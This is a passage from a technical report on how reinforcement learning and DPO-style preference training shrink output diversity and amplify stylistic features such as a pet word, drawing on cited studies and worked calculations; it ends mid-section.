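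In the same study, models trained only on the grade-school problems also improved on harder mathematics tests, which is evidence against the extreme assumption about content. Part of that improvement may have come from a better format, but at least some of what makes an answer correct also seems to transfer between prompts.

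## What does the loss of entropy add?

Once a model settles on one kind of quotation mark, its rollouts contain almost no examples of the other kind, so training can no longer compare the two. The policy entropy of that choice is then close to zero. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks often removes most of a model's entropy in the first few hundred steps. This loss makes a common feature harder to remove and may help other features spread, but it does not explain why a rewarded feature starts to spread.

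### When an update lowers entropy

Adding probability to a token that is already likely lowers entropy, and adding it to a rare token raises entropy. In a choice between two tokens, raising one from 90% to 92% lowers entropy from 0.33 to 0.28 nats, while raising one from 2% to 4% increases it from 0.10 to 0.17. Penalizing a common token raises entropy, and penalizing a rare one lowers it. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives these four cases from a formula for the change in entropy at each token. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check the answers.) In *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) allowed extra updates of one kind at a time, and entropy moved in the predicted direction in all four cases.

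For the idealized update described earlier, which raises each answer's log probability at a rate equal to its advantage, the change in entropy is

dH/dt = −Cov( ln π(y), A(y) )

where H is the entropy, A(y) is the advantage of answer y, and the covariance is taken over the policy's own answers. Entropy falls if likelier answers tend to have higher advantages. For a feature with prevalence p and a reward gap of Δ, the entropy of the choice between including the feature and leaving it out changes at a rate of

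p(1 − p) · Δ · ln( (1 − p)/p )

The logarithm is positive while p is below 50% and negative afterward. As a rare rewarded feature spreads, entropy therefore rises until the feature appears in half of the answers, then falls. The word in the earlier example starts in 2% of answers and has a gap of 0.5. Entropy rises from 0.10 nats to its maximum of 0.69 about 8 units of time after the start, and is back to 0.10 about 16 units after the start. A developer watching only this entropy would see variety grow until the word appeared in half of the answers.

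The turning point comes earlier if the model has more than two options. If the word competes with ten synonyms that share the remaining probability equally, the entropy of the choice starts to fall once the word's probability passes 1 in 11.

### Why a common feature is hard to dislodge

Suppose 99% of a policy's answers contain a list. The chance that a group of eight rollouts includes at least one answer without a list is 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%. In all other groups, every answer contains a list, so any bonus or penalty for lists changes every reward by the same amount and cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's average. The policy learns nothing from these groups about whether to use lists, even if users would prefer prose. The share of groups with at least one list-free answer is 57% when 90% of answers contain a list, and it falls below 1% when 99.9% do.

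Larger groups help, since an alternative with a probability of 1% would appear in 47% of groups of 64. GRPO also reinforces a rare alternative strongly when it does appear, with an advantage of 2.65 if it is the only answer in a group of eight to earn more than the others. Sampling therefore delays a correction but does not rule it out.

The delay is worse for content than for style. In a batch of 512 prompts with eight rollouts each, about 40 groups would include an answer without a list, and what the policy learns from these can affect its answers to other prompts. An unusual answer to one particular question doesn't benefit from other prompts in this way. If it has a probability of 1% and the question comes up ten times in training, the chance that it never appears is 45%.

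Losing variety in content could also make a stylistic feature spread faster. In the earlier example, differences in quality had a standard deviation of 1, and the word accounted for 0.5% of the variance in reward. If the rollouts for each prompt become so similar that that standard deviation falls to 0.2, the same word with the same bonus accounts for 11%. GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, would then give the word's bonus about five times as much weight. This is only a calculation, and the entropy studies described below did not test it.

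A settled feature also outlasts the reward that produced it. If a developer removes the bonus for lists, only the KL penalty pulls their prevalence back. If the developer instead turns a bonus of 0.5 into a penalty of 0.5, the idealized update takes about 2 units of time to bring the prevalence down to 50% from 75%, but about 14 from 99.9%.

Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Shen that, without entropy control, the size of the policy gradient is at most twice the entropy. A policy with almost no entropy therefore learns slowly, whatever the reward. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) observed a practical consequence in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on competition mathematics and then on a benchmark of app-operating tasks. Models that had lost their entropy under GRPO in the first stage did markedly worse in the second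 than models that had kept it. The same happened when the order of the tasks was reversed. Each result is an average of three runs. The experiment tested how well models learn new skills, not how well they unlearn verbal habits, but unlearning a habit also requires the model to try something else.

### How fast entropy falls, and what it buys

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, tracked entropy in 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They trained the models on mathematics and programming problems, sampled eight answers per prompt, and used no KL penalty. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. Accuracy followed entropy closely enough to fit a simple curve:

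R = −a · exp(H) + b

R is accuracy on test problems, H is the average entropy per token, and a and b are constants fitted to each combination of model and data. When entropy reaches zero, accuracy reaches its ceiling of b − a. The curve is nearly straight at low entropies. Accuracy rises by 0.27a as entropy falls from 0.4 to 0.2 nats, and by another 0.22a as it falls from 0.2 to zero. With a and b fitted to the first 36 steps, the curve predicted the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point. Three training algorithms produced the same curve.

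Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* that a model can become more accurate while keeping most of its entropy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and added an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level of 0.37 nats. The model ended with an entropy of 0.31 and an average accuracy of 45.4% on five mathematics benchmarks, while an ordinary GRPO run ended with an entropy of 0.018 and an accuracy of 45.0%. Cui and colleagues had warned that their relation between entropy and accuracy might not be universal, since other researchers had seen different patterns with other models and data. The relation describes training in which nobody controls entropy, and it does not show that better answers require a narrower range of answers.

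Low entropy does not show that a model's confidence is well founded. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO raised the probabilities the model assigned to both its correct and its incorrect answers, and narrowed the gap between the two.

### Which updates are responsible

Jin and colleagues also trained one model using only tokens whose advantage was zero or positive, and another using only tokens whose advantage was zero or negative. Entropy fell to 0.015 nats in the first model and rose to 0.88 in the second. Hao and colleagues got the same outcome in a similar pair of experiments. Positive advantages lower entropy because a model mostly samples tokens that are already likely, so most rewards go to these tokens. Each reward also takes probability away from the tokens that the model did not sample, even if they would have been good. Rewarding a rare token still raises entropy, but such updates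 are too few to offset the rest.

However, the updates that raise entropy and those that lower it can nearly cancel. Cui and colleagues calculated each token's contribution to the covariance in the first training step of one model. The top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65 and the top 20% averaged 0.35, but the average over all tokens was only 0.003, so large positive and negative contributions must have nearly canceled. Hao and colleagues found this estimate inaccurate because it treats all prompts in a batch as having the same entropy. Its correlation with the actual changes in entropy was at most 0.05, compared with about 0.4 for their own formula. But if opposing updates do nearly cancel, a small technical change could decide whether entropy rises or falls, and several experiments fit this.

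### Why GRPO loses more entropy than DAPO

DAPO is a variant of GRPO that changes, among other things, how far a token's probability can move within a batch. GRPO usually keeps PPO's limits, which are 1.2 times the old probability for rewarded tokens and 0.8 times for penalized ones. DAPO raises the upper limit to 1.28 and keeps the lower one at 0.8.

The upper limit mainly affects rare tokens. A token with a probability of 90% can never become 1.2 times as probable, but one with a probability of 1% reaches the limit at 1.2%. The limit therefore blocks many of the updates that would raise entropy and few of those that would lower it. A token that rose to the limit in every batch would need about 22 batches to go from 1% to 50% under GRPO and about 16 under DAPO.

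The lower limit has the opposite effect, because it protects rare tokens from further penalties. Entropy ended at 0.018 nats under ordinary GRPO, 0.016 when Jin and colleagues loosened the lower limit, and 0.047 when they tightened it. Raising only the upper limit, to 1.28, left entropy at 0.54 nats, higher than when training began.

Petrenko and colleagues found that GRPO removed nearly 90% of the entropy in their experiments, while DAPO kept considerably more and sometimes increased it. They attribute GRPO's loss to its equal upper and lower limits and its repeated updates on the same batch of rollouts. They also found a numerical cause. Common training software rounds log probabilities to a 16-bit format, which makes the computed ratio between new and old probabilities slightly too large on average, so rewarded tokens hit the upper limit too early and penalized tokens hit the lower limit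 too late. In one setting, DAPO lost its entropy with the usual software but gained entropy after the researchers fixed the rounding and switched to a more precise 16-bit format. Petrenko and colleagues suspect that numerical errors caused some of the entropy collapses others have reported.

The effect of the repeated updates is less clear. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, entropy ended at 0.118 nats with one update per batch, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four. But Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on the same dataset in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, and entropy fell from about 0.25 to nearly zero, mostly within 50 steps, with either one update or eight. Their main experiments used a learning rate nearly three times as high for training with one update, which might explain the difference. Repeated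 updates seem to speed up the loss of entropy, but a single update per batch does not prevent it.

### When only one strategy is left

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, study a coarser kind of narrowing. They group a model's solutions to a problem into strategies. Two solutions belong to the same strategy if rewarding one makes the other more probable and both respond similarly to updates on other solutions. In a test on mathematics problems, these groups largely matched methods that a person would recognize.

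They prove that, under certain conditions on the learning rate and answer length, GRPO, DAPO and a related method concentrate nearly all the probability for a given prompt on one strategy. They also prove that a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to stay accurate across many problems, so accuracy must eventually drop if training keeps removing strategies. In their experiments, two model families improved for a while and then abruptly lost accuracy under five training recipes, two of which included a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. However, the models that Cui and colleagues trained lost nearly all their entropy and only stopped improving, so such a drop is not inevitable.

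Another theorem in the paper applies more directly to preference rewards. It shows that under any fixed KL penalty, however strong, one strategy can dominate if its reward advantage is large enough relative to β. This agrees with the formula for the best policy.

### What carries over to preference rewards

None of these entropy experiments used a reward model trained on preferences. The entropy formulas contain only probabilities and advantages, so they apply to any reward. But preference training differs from training on checkable answers in ways that could increase or reduce the loss of entropy.

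When every rollout for a mathematics problem is correct, all of them earn the same reward and GRPO makes no update. But a reward model almost never gives two different answers exactly the same score. Training can therefore keep favoring one answer over another long after all of them are good, and entropy can keep falling.

In mathematics, likely answers tend to have high advantages because a capable model is more often right when it is confident. Preference rewards may follow a similar pattern if raters favor typical text, as Zhang and colleagues argue. The reward then includes a term α · ln π_base(y|x). At the start of training, when the policy is still close to the pretrained model, this term adds about α · Var(ln π) to the covariance between log probability and advantage. A positive α lowers entropy from the first step, unless the most useful answers tend to be unlikely. Rewarding a rare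 tic such as "goblin", by contrast, initially raises entropy.

The KL penalty is probably the largest difference, because preference training usually has one and most of these experiments did not. When Cui and colleagues added a penalty, entropy stabilized but accuracy fell. The size of β determines whether a feature gets locked in. At β = 0.1, the best policy uses the word from the earlier example in 75% of answers, and 90% of groups of eight answers still include at least one without it. The entropy of the choice is 0.56 nats, higher than before training. At β = 0.05, the word appears in 99.8% of answers, and fewer than 2% of groups include an answer without it.

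### Diversity after each stage of training

Token entropy measures uncertainty about the next token. Researchers studying preference training have more often measured how much finished answers to the same prompt differ in wording or meaning. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), Kirk and colleagues found in 2024 that RLHF with PPO made a model's summaries less varied, both for the same text and across different texts, but found no meaningful difference for instruction following.

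Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured diversity after each training stage in three lines of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, a family of open models. The Think line learned to reason from examples written by two other models. The Instruct line started from the fine-tuned Think model and learned from a broader mix of data. The RL-Zero line used only reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or DPO. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 datasets and calculated the average distance between vectors representing the answers' meanings. The table shows how much of the pretrained model's diversity remained.

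| Line of models | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | 93% |

The DPO column is the most relevant here because DPO was the only stage that used preferences. DPO removed 23 percentage points of diversity in Instruct but only 4 in Think, which had already lost most of its diversity during fine-tuning. The effect of preference training therefore depends on what came before it, but the two lines differ in both their data and their starting points, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

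RL-Zero kept nearly all of its diversity even though it was trained with a variant of GRPO and no KL penalty, the kind of training that often depletes entropy. This may be because many of the 15 datasets, such as one for story writing, had little to do with its training. Jin and colleagues likewise found that entropy fell less on prompts unlike the training data. On grade-school mathematics, which is much closer to that data, the reinforcement learning stage of Instruct removed 37% of the original diversity.

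Some of the lost diversity consisted of mistakes, so Karouzos and colleagues also compared only the correct answers. On one programming benchmark, 38% of the loss remained, so most of it came from removing wrong answers. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% remained. In story writing, where no answer is wrong, 16 samples from the pretrained model were about as varied as 6.9 completely different stories, compared with 2.6 for the finished Think and Instruct models. A language model acting as judge still preferred the finished models' stories more than 97% of the time.

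In these stories, Think's lexical variety, which counts distinct words and phrases, rose from 0.23 in the pretrained model to 0.80, while its diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The pretrained model's low lexical score may partly reflect repetitive text, because the researchers sampled from it at a lower temperature than its developers recommend, but a varied vocabulary still does not imply varied content.

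Token entropy is little help in detecting a change in any single feature. A 200-token answer with an average entropy of 0.25 nats per token has a total entropy of 50 nats. When a feature goes from appearing in half of all answers to appearing in every answer, that total falls by only 0.69 nats. Sixteen stories can also have different plots and all mention a goblin, so a model could score well on every one of these measures and still have a tic.

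Skobelev and colleagues compared models with people instead of with their own earlier versions. They divided the average similarity between two independent answers from a model by the same figure for people. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people. On questions from three large social surveys, three of the four instruction-tuned models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so they were less diverse than the respondents. On programming problems, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models wrote more varied solutions than people did. Fine-tuning on enough human answers brought the ratios closer to 1, whether they started above or below it. Training a language model therefore does not inevitably cause collapse. However, the study did not isolate preference optimization, and a model that is more varied than people can still be less varied than it was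 before that stage.

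## Does DPO amplify features in the same way?

In theory it does. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the KL-regularized objective, so the best policy is the same, and a word that initially appears in 2% of answers and has a reward gap of 0.5 should again reach 75% at β = 0.1. Trained models often deviate from this prediction. DPO can spread a rewarded feature further than the formula predicts, spread a feature that nobody rewarded, or even reduce a feature that won every comparison.

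DPO and PPO share an optimum only if raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the dataset contains many comparisons of every answer the model could give, and the model can fit them all. Real datasets hold a few answers per prompt, and DPO trains only on those. PPO samples new answers as it trains, so text that becomes more probable gets its own score and KL penalty.

### When one answer always wins

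Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, pointed out a problem with very consistent preferences. Let D be the increase in the log probability of the chosen answer since the start of training, minus the increase for the rejected one. If the chosen answer wins a fraction w of its comparisons with the other, the DPO loss is lowest when

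β · D = ln( w / (1 − w) )

The right side is the reward gap for that win rate, and it is infinite at 100%. The loss then keeps falling as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero. An infinite gap stays infinite when divided by any β, so the KL penalty no longer restrains the policy.

Such pairs are the normal case. If a dataset has one label per pair, the chosen answer has won 100% of its comparisons, even if a larger group of raters would have split 62 to 38. With three labels per pair, all three would still agree 29% of the time at that split. Ordinary RLHF starts from the same labels, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that the reward model usually underfits them, so it assigns finite reward gaps, which the KL penalty can restrain.

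When a feature appears in many pairs, disagreement between the pairs limits the gap. The earlier word won 216 comparisons and lost 176, so the best compromise is again a gap of about 0.20. The argument applies in full to features that never lose. An AI judge can produce such features by always choosing the version with a list. They can also arise by chance. If raters are indifferent to a word that appears in only five pairs, on one side of each, it has a 3% chance of winning all five.

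Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed an alternative called IPO (identity preference optimization), which gives D a fixed target:

L = E( ( D − 1/(2τ) )² )

where τ is the weight of the KL penalty. At τ = 0.1 the target is 5 nats, and the loss rises again if D goes beyond it. For a feature that wins a fraction w of otherwise equal pairs, the best compromise is (w − ½)/τ. The table shows how much each method would raise a feature's log odds if the model could adjust that feature alone. A τ of 0.025 makes the two methods agree on weak preferences.

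| Win rate of the feature | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, τ = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 60% | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| 75% | 11.0 | 10.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 19.6 |
| 100% | no limit | 20.0 |

IPO limits the effect of consistent preferences but does little to limit the effect of slight ones. If half of the answers initially contain lists, and lists win 60% of comparisons, their share would rise to 98% in both columns. A larger τ in IPO or a larger β in DPO would limit this increase.

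The limit can also be looser than it looks. In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) note that a common software library runs IPO with log probabilities averaged over an answer's tokens, which IPO's inventors later said works better. The target then applies to the average per token, so at τ = 0.1 the target difference of 5 nats per token adds up to 1,000 nats over 200 tokens.

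A fixed target doesn't protect against chance either. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) constructed a case with three possible answers, where the data cover the good answers well but include a poor one in only a single comparison. If the poor answer happens to win, DPO and IPO both give it far too much probability. There is at least a 10% chance that the resulting policy falls short of the best one by more than 0.15 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. This holds for every β and τ, and it doesn't require the unlimited rewards that the argument for IPO relies on.

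### What the loss leaves open

A DPO training step on one pair moves the model's weights in the direction

β · c · ( ∇ log π(y_c|x) − ∇ log π(y_r|x) ),  where c = σ( −β · D )

The symbol ∇ is the gradient, the direction in weight space that raises a quantity fastest. The step therefore pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The factor c starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the model separates the pair. By the time β · D reaches 5, c is only about 1% of its initial value and learning from that pair has nearly stopped, but a gap of 5 is already ten times the gap that matches a 62% preference.

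Both the loss and the factor c depend only on how much the chosen answer's log probability has changed relative to the rejected answer's. Suppose that both answers begin with a log probability of −200 and that β = 0.1. Training could raise the chosen answer to −180 and leave the rejected one alone, leave the chosen one alone and lower the rejected one to −220, or lower the chosen one to −220 and the rejected one to −240. The loss is 0.13 in all three cases. In the last case both answers have become far less probable, so other text must have become more probable, and the loss does not determine which text.

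*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes an argument that DPO must always lower the likelihood of the chosen answers, because their average log ratio is the negative of a KL divergence. The argument holds when the chosen answers are typical samples from the reference policy, as they may be after supervised fine-tuning on them, because a policy that moves away from the reference makes the reference's own samples less probable on average.

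This decline can accompany ordinary amplification. If a word goes from appearing in 2% of answers to 50%, answers with the word gain 3.2 nats of log-likelihood and answers without it lose 0.67. The average log-likelihood of samples from the reference policy then falls by 0.60 nats. Falling likelihoods in a DPO run therefore do not mean that rewarded features are becoming rarer.

### Likelihood displacement

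Sometimes the lost probability goes to unwanted answers. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) coined the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the average log probability of chosen answers while the loss improves. They showed it in a very simple task, where a model reads one statement and says in a single token whether it agrees. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and the probability of "Yes" rose. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of the exact token "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but most of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as "yes". IPO gave similar results.

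The explanation involves the network's last layer, which computes a score, or logit, for each possible token by multiplying the model's hidden state (a list of numbers that summarizes the text so far) by that token's vector. A DPO step moves the hidden state along the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". Whatever the two words share, such as negation, largely cancels in the subtraction. The step therefore raises the logit of any token whose vector points along what is left, even a token with the opposite meaning.

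In an invented example, each token has two coordinates, the first for yes or no and the second for how ordinary a reply it is. "No" is (−1, 1), "Never" is (−1.5, 0) and "Yes" is (1, 1), so the difference between "No" and "Never" is (0.5, 1). Moving the hidden state by three times that difference adds 1.5 to the logit of "No", subtracts 2.25 from "Never", and adds 4.5 to "Yes". If the three tokens started at 85%, 5% and 10%, "Yes" ends at 70% and "No" at 30%. The model now ranks "No" much further above "Never", as the loss requires.

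For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a score for how similar the chosen and rejected answers are in the model's hidden states. On subsets of the preference dataset UltraFeedback, the pairs with the highest scores lowered the chosen answers' probability the most, and those with the lowest scores raised it. The number of words by which two answers differed did not predict the drops.

Their refusal experiment is the clearest case of DPO making a rewarded feature less common. They sampled two answers to each unsafe prompt, labeled refusals as better than non-refusals, and used a reward model to choose when both answers refused or neither did. A refusal therefore won every comparison against a non-refusal, and the ideal policy would have refused more often. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4% of the prompts, down from 74.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT refused 54.8%, down from 80.5%.

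For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. These pairs gave refusing no advantage, but training on them lowered the probability of the rejected refusal and often of the chosen one too. When Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs with two refusals, or only on pairs with two non-refusals, refusal rates fell as they had on the full dataset. Training on the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers prevented the fall. A property that both answers share cancels out with PPO or best-of-n, but training on such pairs with DPO can change how common the property is.

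Razin and colleagues also note that DPO often works well for general instruction following, so displacement is probably harmless in much ordinary training. Their refusal data contained unusually many pairs of nearly equivalent answers, but any developer who samples pairs from an already trained model could end up with similar data.

### When two answers share most of their words

Yuan and colleagues explain why the chosen and rejected answers tend to move together. Let g_c and g_r be the gradients of their log probabilities. For a small training step,

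change in log π(y_c) ≈ C · ( ‖g_c‖² − ⟨g_c, g_r⟩ )
change in log π(y_r) ≈ C · ( ⟨g_c, g_r⟩ − ‖g_r‖² )

C is a positive number that includes the step size, ‖g‖² is the squared length of a gradient, and ⟨g_c, g_r⟩ is the inner product, which is large if both answers depend on the weights in similar ways. If the squared lengths are 4 for the chosen answer and 9 for the rejected one, and the inner product is 5, the log-probability of the chosen answer falls by C and that of the rejected one by 4C. The difference grows by 3C even though both answers become less probable. Yuan and colleagues call this coupling gradient entanglement. It can also make both answers more probable, depending on the lengths of the gradients. In their DPO runs on summarization, both probabilities usually fell.

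Shared words make the inner product large. Yuan and colleagues analyze two answers that differ by one word in the middle, using a simplified model with adjustable logits at each position. Words before the difference keep their probabilities, and the chosen word becomes more probable. The shared words after it become less probable, provided they were at least as likely after the chosen word as after the rejected one. This happens because the training step pushes these later words up after the chosen word and pushes them down more strongly after the rejected word, and the two contexts are nearly identical.

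They tested this by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. The chosen answer gained probability only when each answer was a single word, "Positive" or "Negative". It lost probability when both answers continued with "sentiment", and lost more when they continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for the shared words were very similar.

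A pet word is often the one word that differs between the two answers. Suppose both describe a software bug in the same way, except that the chosen one calls it a "goblin" and the rejected one a "problem". DPO makes "goblin" more probable at that point even if likelihood displacement makes the chosen answer as a whole less probable, so the word can still spread.

DPO may also teach a rare word faster than reinforcement learning does. In GRPO or PPO, the policy learns about a word only when it samples that word, but in DPO the dataset determines how often the word comes up. In a model with a separate logit for each word, a DPO step raises the logit of "goblin" (chosen) and lowers that of "problem" (rejected) by the same amount, however rare "goblin" was before. If the chosen answers came from another model that already used the word often, the new model could learn to do the same without ever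 having written it.

### Squeezing toward what is already likely

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) traced where the probability goes when the chosen and rejected answers both lose it. Much of it goes to the tokens that were already most likely. They call this the squeezing effect, and it follows from how the model turns logits into probabilities.

Suppose the next token is A with probability 70%, B with 20%, C with 9% or D with 1%, and D belongs to a rejected answer. Lowering D's log probability by gradient descent lowers D's logit and raises each of the others in proportion to its current probability, so A's rises the most. After one large step (of size 2 in logit space), A is at 87%, B at 9%, C at 3% and D at 0.04%. Most of A's gain comes from B and C, which each lose more than half of their probability, because D had only 1% to begin with.

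If the rejected token is A instead, the same step lowers A to 48% and raises B to 37% and C to 13%. Squeezing is therefore worst when the rejected text was already unlikely, which is common when the pairs come from other models.

Ren and Sutherland trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the probability of many kinds of answers during DPO. The chosen answers, the rejected ones and rephrased versions of both all became less likely. They also recorded the model's most likely token at every position in each chosen answer. The total log probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Supervised fine-tuning had raised the log probability of the chosen answers by less, from −130 to −90.

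They also tested the explanation by first fine-tuning a model on both the chosen and the rejected answers, so that the rejected ones were no longer unlikely when DPO began. Other answers then lost probability more slowly, and the most likely tokens gained it more slowly. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred this model's answers to those of a model trained with the ordinary pipeline 69% of the time, and Claude did so 60% of the time.

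Squeezing can amplify a feature without any reward for it. If a model already tends to begin with "Certainly!", every rejected answer with an unlikely opening raises the probability of "Certainly!", even if that opening never affected a rater's choice. A rewarded word that is still rare gains probability directly from the pairs it wins, but loses some to squeezing until it becomes the most likely choice at some position in the answer. The KL-regularized optimum has no such bias, because it preserves the ratio between the probabilities of equally rewarded answers. Ren and Sutherland measured the probabilities of answers and tokens, not the prevalence of features, so these effects on features are inferences from the mechanism.

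Simply weakening the push against rejected answers may have a downside. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, attributes squeezing to rejected answers that are too easy to tell apart from chosen ones, for which the factor c does not shrink the push enough. But *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) finds that lowering rejected answers helps later in DPO training and may partly explain why DPO generalizes better than supervised fine-tuning.

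### Collapse onto tokens that nobody rewarded

Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme failure in *ECHO*. They trained Llama-2-7B on 5,383 lists of four answers about driving situations, ranked by how severe the physical consequences would be. Their main loss resembles DPO's but differs in two important ways. It scores an answer by its average log probability per token, and it has no reference model.

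Training succeeded by the usual measure, since the model gave the best answer the highest score on 99.5% of 600 new lists. But almost every answer it wrote broke down into repetitions of "textt", a token that the original model had ranked near the bottom of its vocabulary. Li and colleagues found that 89% of the probability other tokens had lost since the start of training had gone to "textt".

The same training made 14 of 17 base models collapse, though some took six times as many steps. In 12 of these, a single token came to dominate the output, and in the other two, most samples cycled through forms of "collision" or "crash". Llama-3.2-3B remained nearly as fluent as before, even though the log-probability of its rejected answers had fallen by more than 30 nats per token.

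Li and colleagues traced the collapse to a shift in the final hidden states. They subtracted the original model's hidden state from the trained model's at every position and averaged the differences to get what they call the common-mode offset. It was almost the same for every prompt, and similar for chosen and rejected answers. Adding it to the original model lowered the scores of both by 15 to 65 nats per token in four collapsing runs, but changed the gap between them by only 0.2 to 2.7 nats on average. Because the loss depends on that gap, it does little to limit the offset.

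The last layer turns the offset into a bonus for certain tokens at every position. A token becomes the top choice once its bonus exceeds the lead that the original model's top choice had over it, typically 17 to 39 nats. Li and colleagues call the ratio of bonus to lead the dose. In 510 snapshots from ten collapsing models, no token with a median dose below 1 was the top choice at more than half of the positions.

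Four interventions support the claim that the offset causes the collapse:

- Adding only the offset to the original model's hidden states put the collapse token on top at nearly every position, while adding only the rest of the change rarely did.
- When Li and colleagues subtracted the offset before computing the loss on rejected answers, Llama-2-7B did not collapse.
- Adding the offset while an untrained copy was writing made it repeat the token on every new prompt. Random shifts of the same size did not.
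- Subtracting half of the offset's effect on the logits of the collapsed model reduced degenerate answers from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts.

Together these experiments are strong evidence, because they both create and remove the collapse. The offset also matters more than any particular token. When Li and colleagues removed the part that favored the winning token, the model collapsed onto another token.

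Ordinary DPO showed the shift but not the collapse. The table compares losses on UltraFeedback pairs, with Llama-2-7B as the starting model. SimPO is a popular variant of DPO that also averages over tokens and drops the reference model. "Demand" is the difference per token at which a loss has nearly stopped pushing the two answers apart.

| Loss | Training length | Demand (nats per token) | Size of offset | Dose | Degenerate samples |
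|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 1× | 42 | 84 | 1.92 | 99% |
| Per-token ranking with a reference model | 1× | 42 | 79 | 1.91 | 99% |
| SimPO, all weights trained | 1× | 2.4 | 65 | 0.33 | 0.7% |
| SimPO, all weights trained | 3× | 2.4 | 85 | 1.29 | 80% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 1× | 0.3 | 14 | 0.08 | 3% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 3× | 0.3 | 44 | 0.12 | 1% |

A reference model did not prevent the collapse. Li and colleagues attribute DPO's safety at its usual β to the small difference in log probability that its loss requires. DPO sums log probabilities over the whole answer, so a difference of 50 nats, spread over an average of 182 tokens, is enough. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the dose still did not pass 1 when they lowered β as far as 0.0003, which raises the required difference to about 92 nats per token.

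Ranking accuracy did not reveal the problem. Across 17 Llama-2 runs, models that ranked new answers more accurately tended to write answers that a separate reward model scored lower (a rank correlation of −0.78). The runs used several losses, so part of the correlation reflects differences between losses such as SimPO and DPO. It does not show that better ranking makes a given DPO run worse.

This collapse is a different failure from the amplification of a rewarded feature. Most of the single tokens that took over after training on the driving lists never appeared in the training text, so no rater could have preferred them and they had no reward gap to amplify. The collapse also differs from squeezing, which favors tokens that were already likely. A DPO-trained model that overuses lists or "goblin" still writes fluent answers, and the overuse more likely comes from the pairs in its dataset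 or from what the model already tended to write.

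## What happens when a model is trained on its own outputs?

Developers often train a model in rounds. They sample answers from it, select or label them, train on the result, and repeat with the new model. If one round strengthens a habit, that habit is more common in the next round's data. If the developer also uses the latest model as the reference policy in each round, a reward gap that has little effect in one round can put a feature in most answers after a few rounds.

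### How rounds compound

Suppose that the reward stays the same, that every round reaches the best policy, and that this policy becomes the reference for the next round. Apart from rescaling, each round multiplies an answer's probability by exp(r/β) again, so after k rounds

new odds = original odds · exp( kΔ / β )

A word that initially appears in 2% of answers and raises the reward by 0.1 accounts for about 0.02% of the variance in reward if quality has a standard deviation of 1. At β = 0.1, each round of training multiplies the word's odds by e, or about 2.7.

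| Round | Prevalence, reference updated | KL for the word since the last round (nats) | KL for the word since the start (nats) | Prevalence, reference fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 5% |
| 2 | 13% | 0.04 | 0.14 | 5% |
| 3 | 29% | 0.09 | 0.55 | 5% |
| 4 | 53% | 0.12 | 1.4 | 5% |
| 5 | 75% | 0.11 | 2.4 | 5% |

If the original model remains the reference, the best policy is the same in every round and the word stays at 5%. If each round instead uses the previous round's model as the reference, five rounds have the same effect as one round at β = 0.02. The KL penalty does little to prevent this because it measures only the change since the previous round.

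Real training rounds usually stop before reaching the best policy, so a word would spread more slowly than the table shows, but it would still become more common in every round.

### Fine-tuning on the best samples

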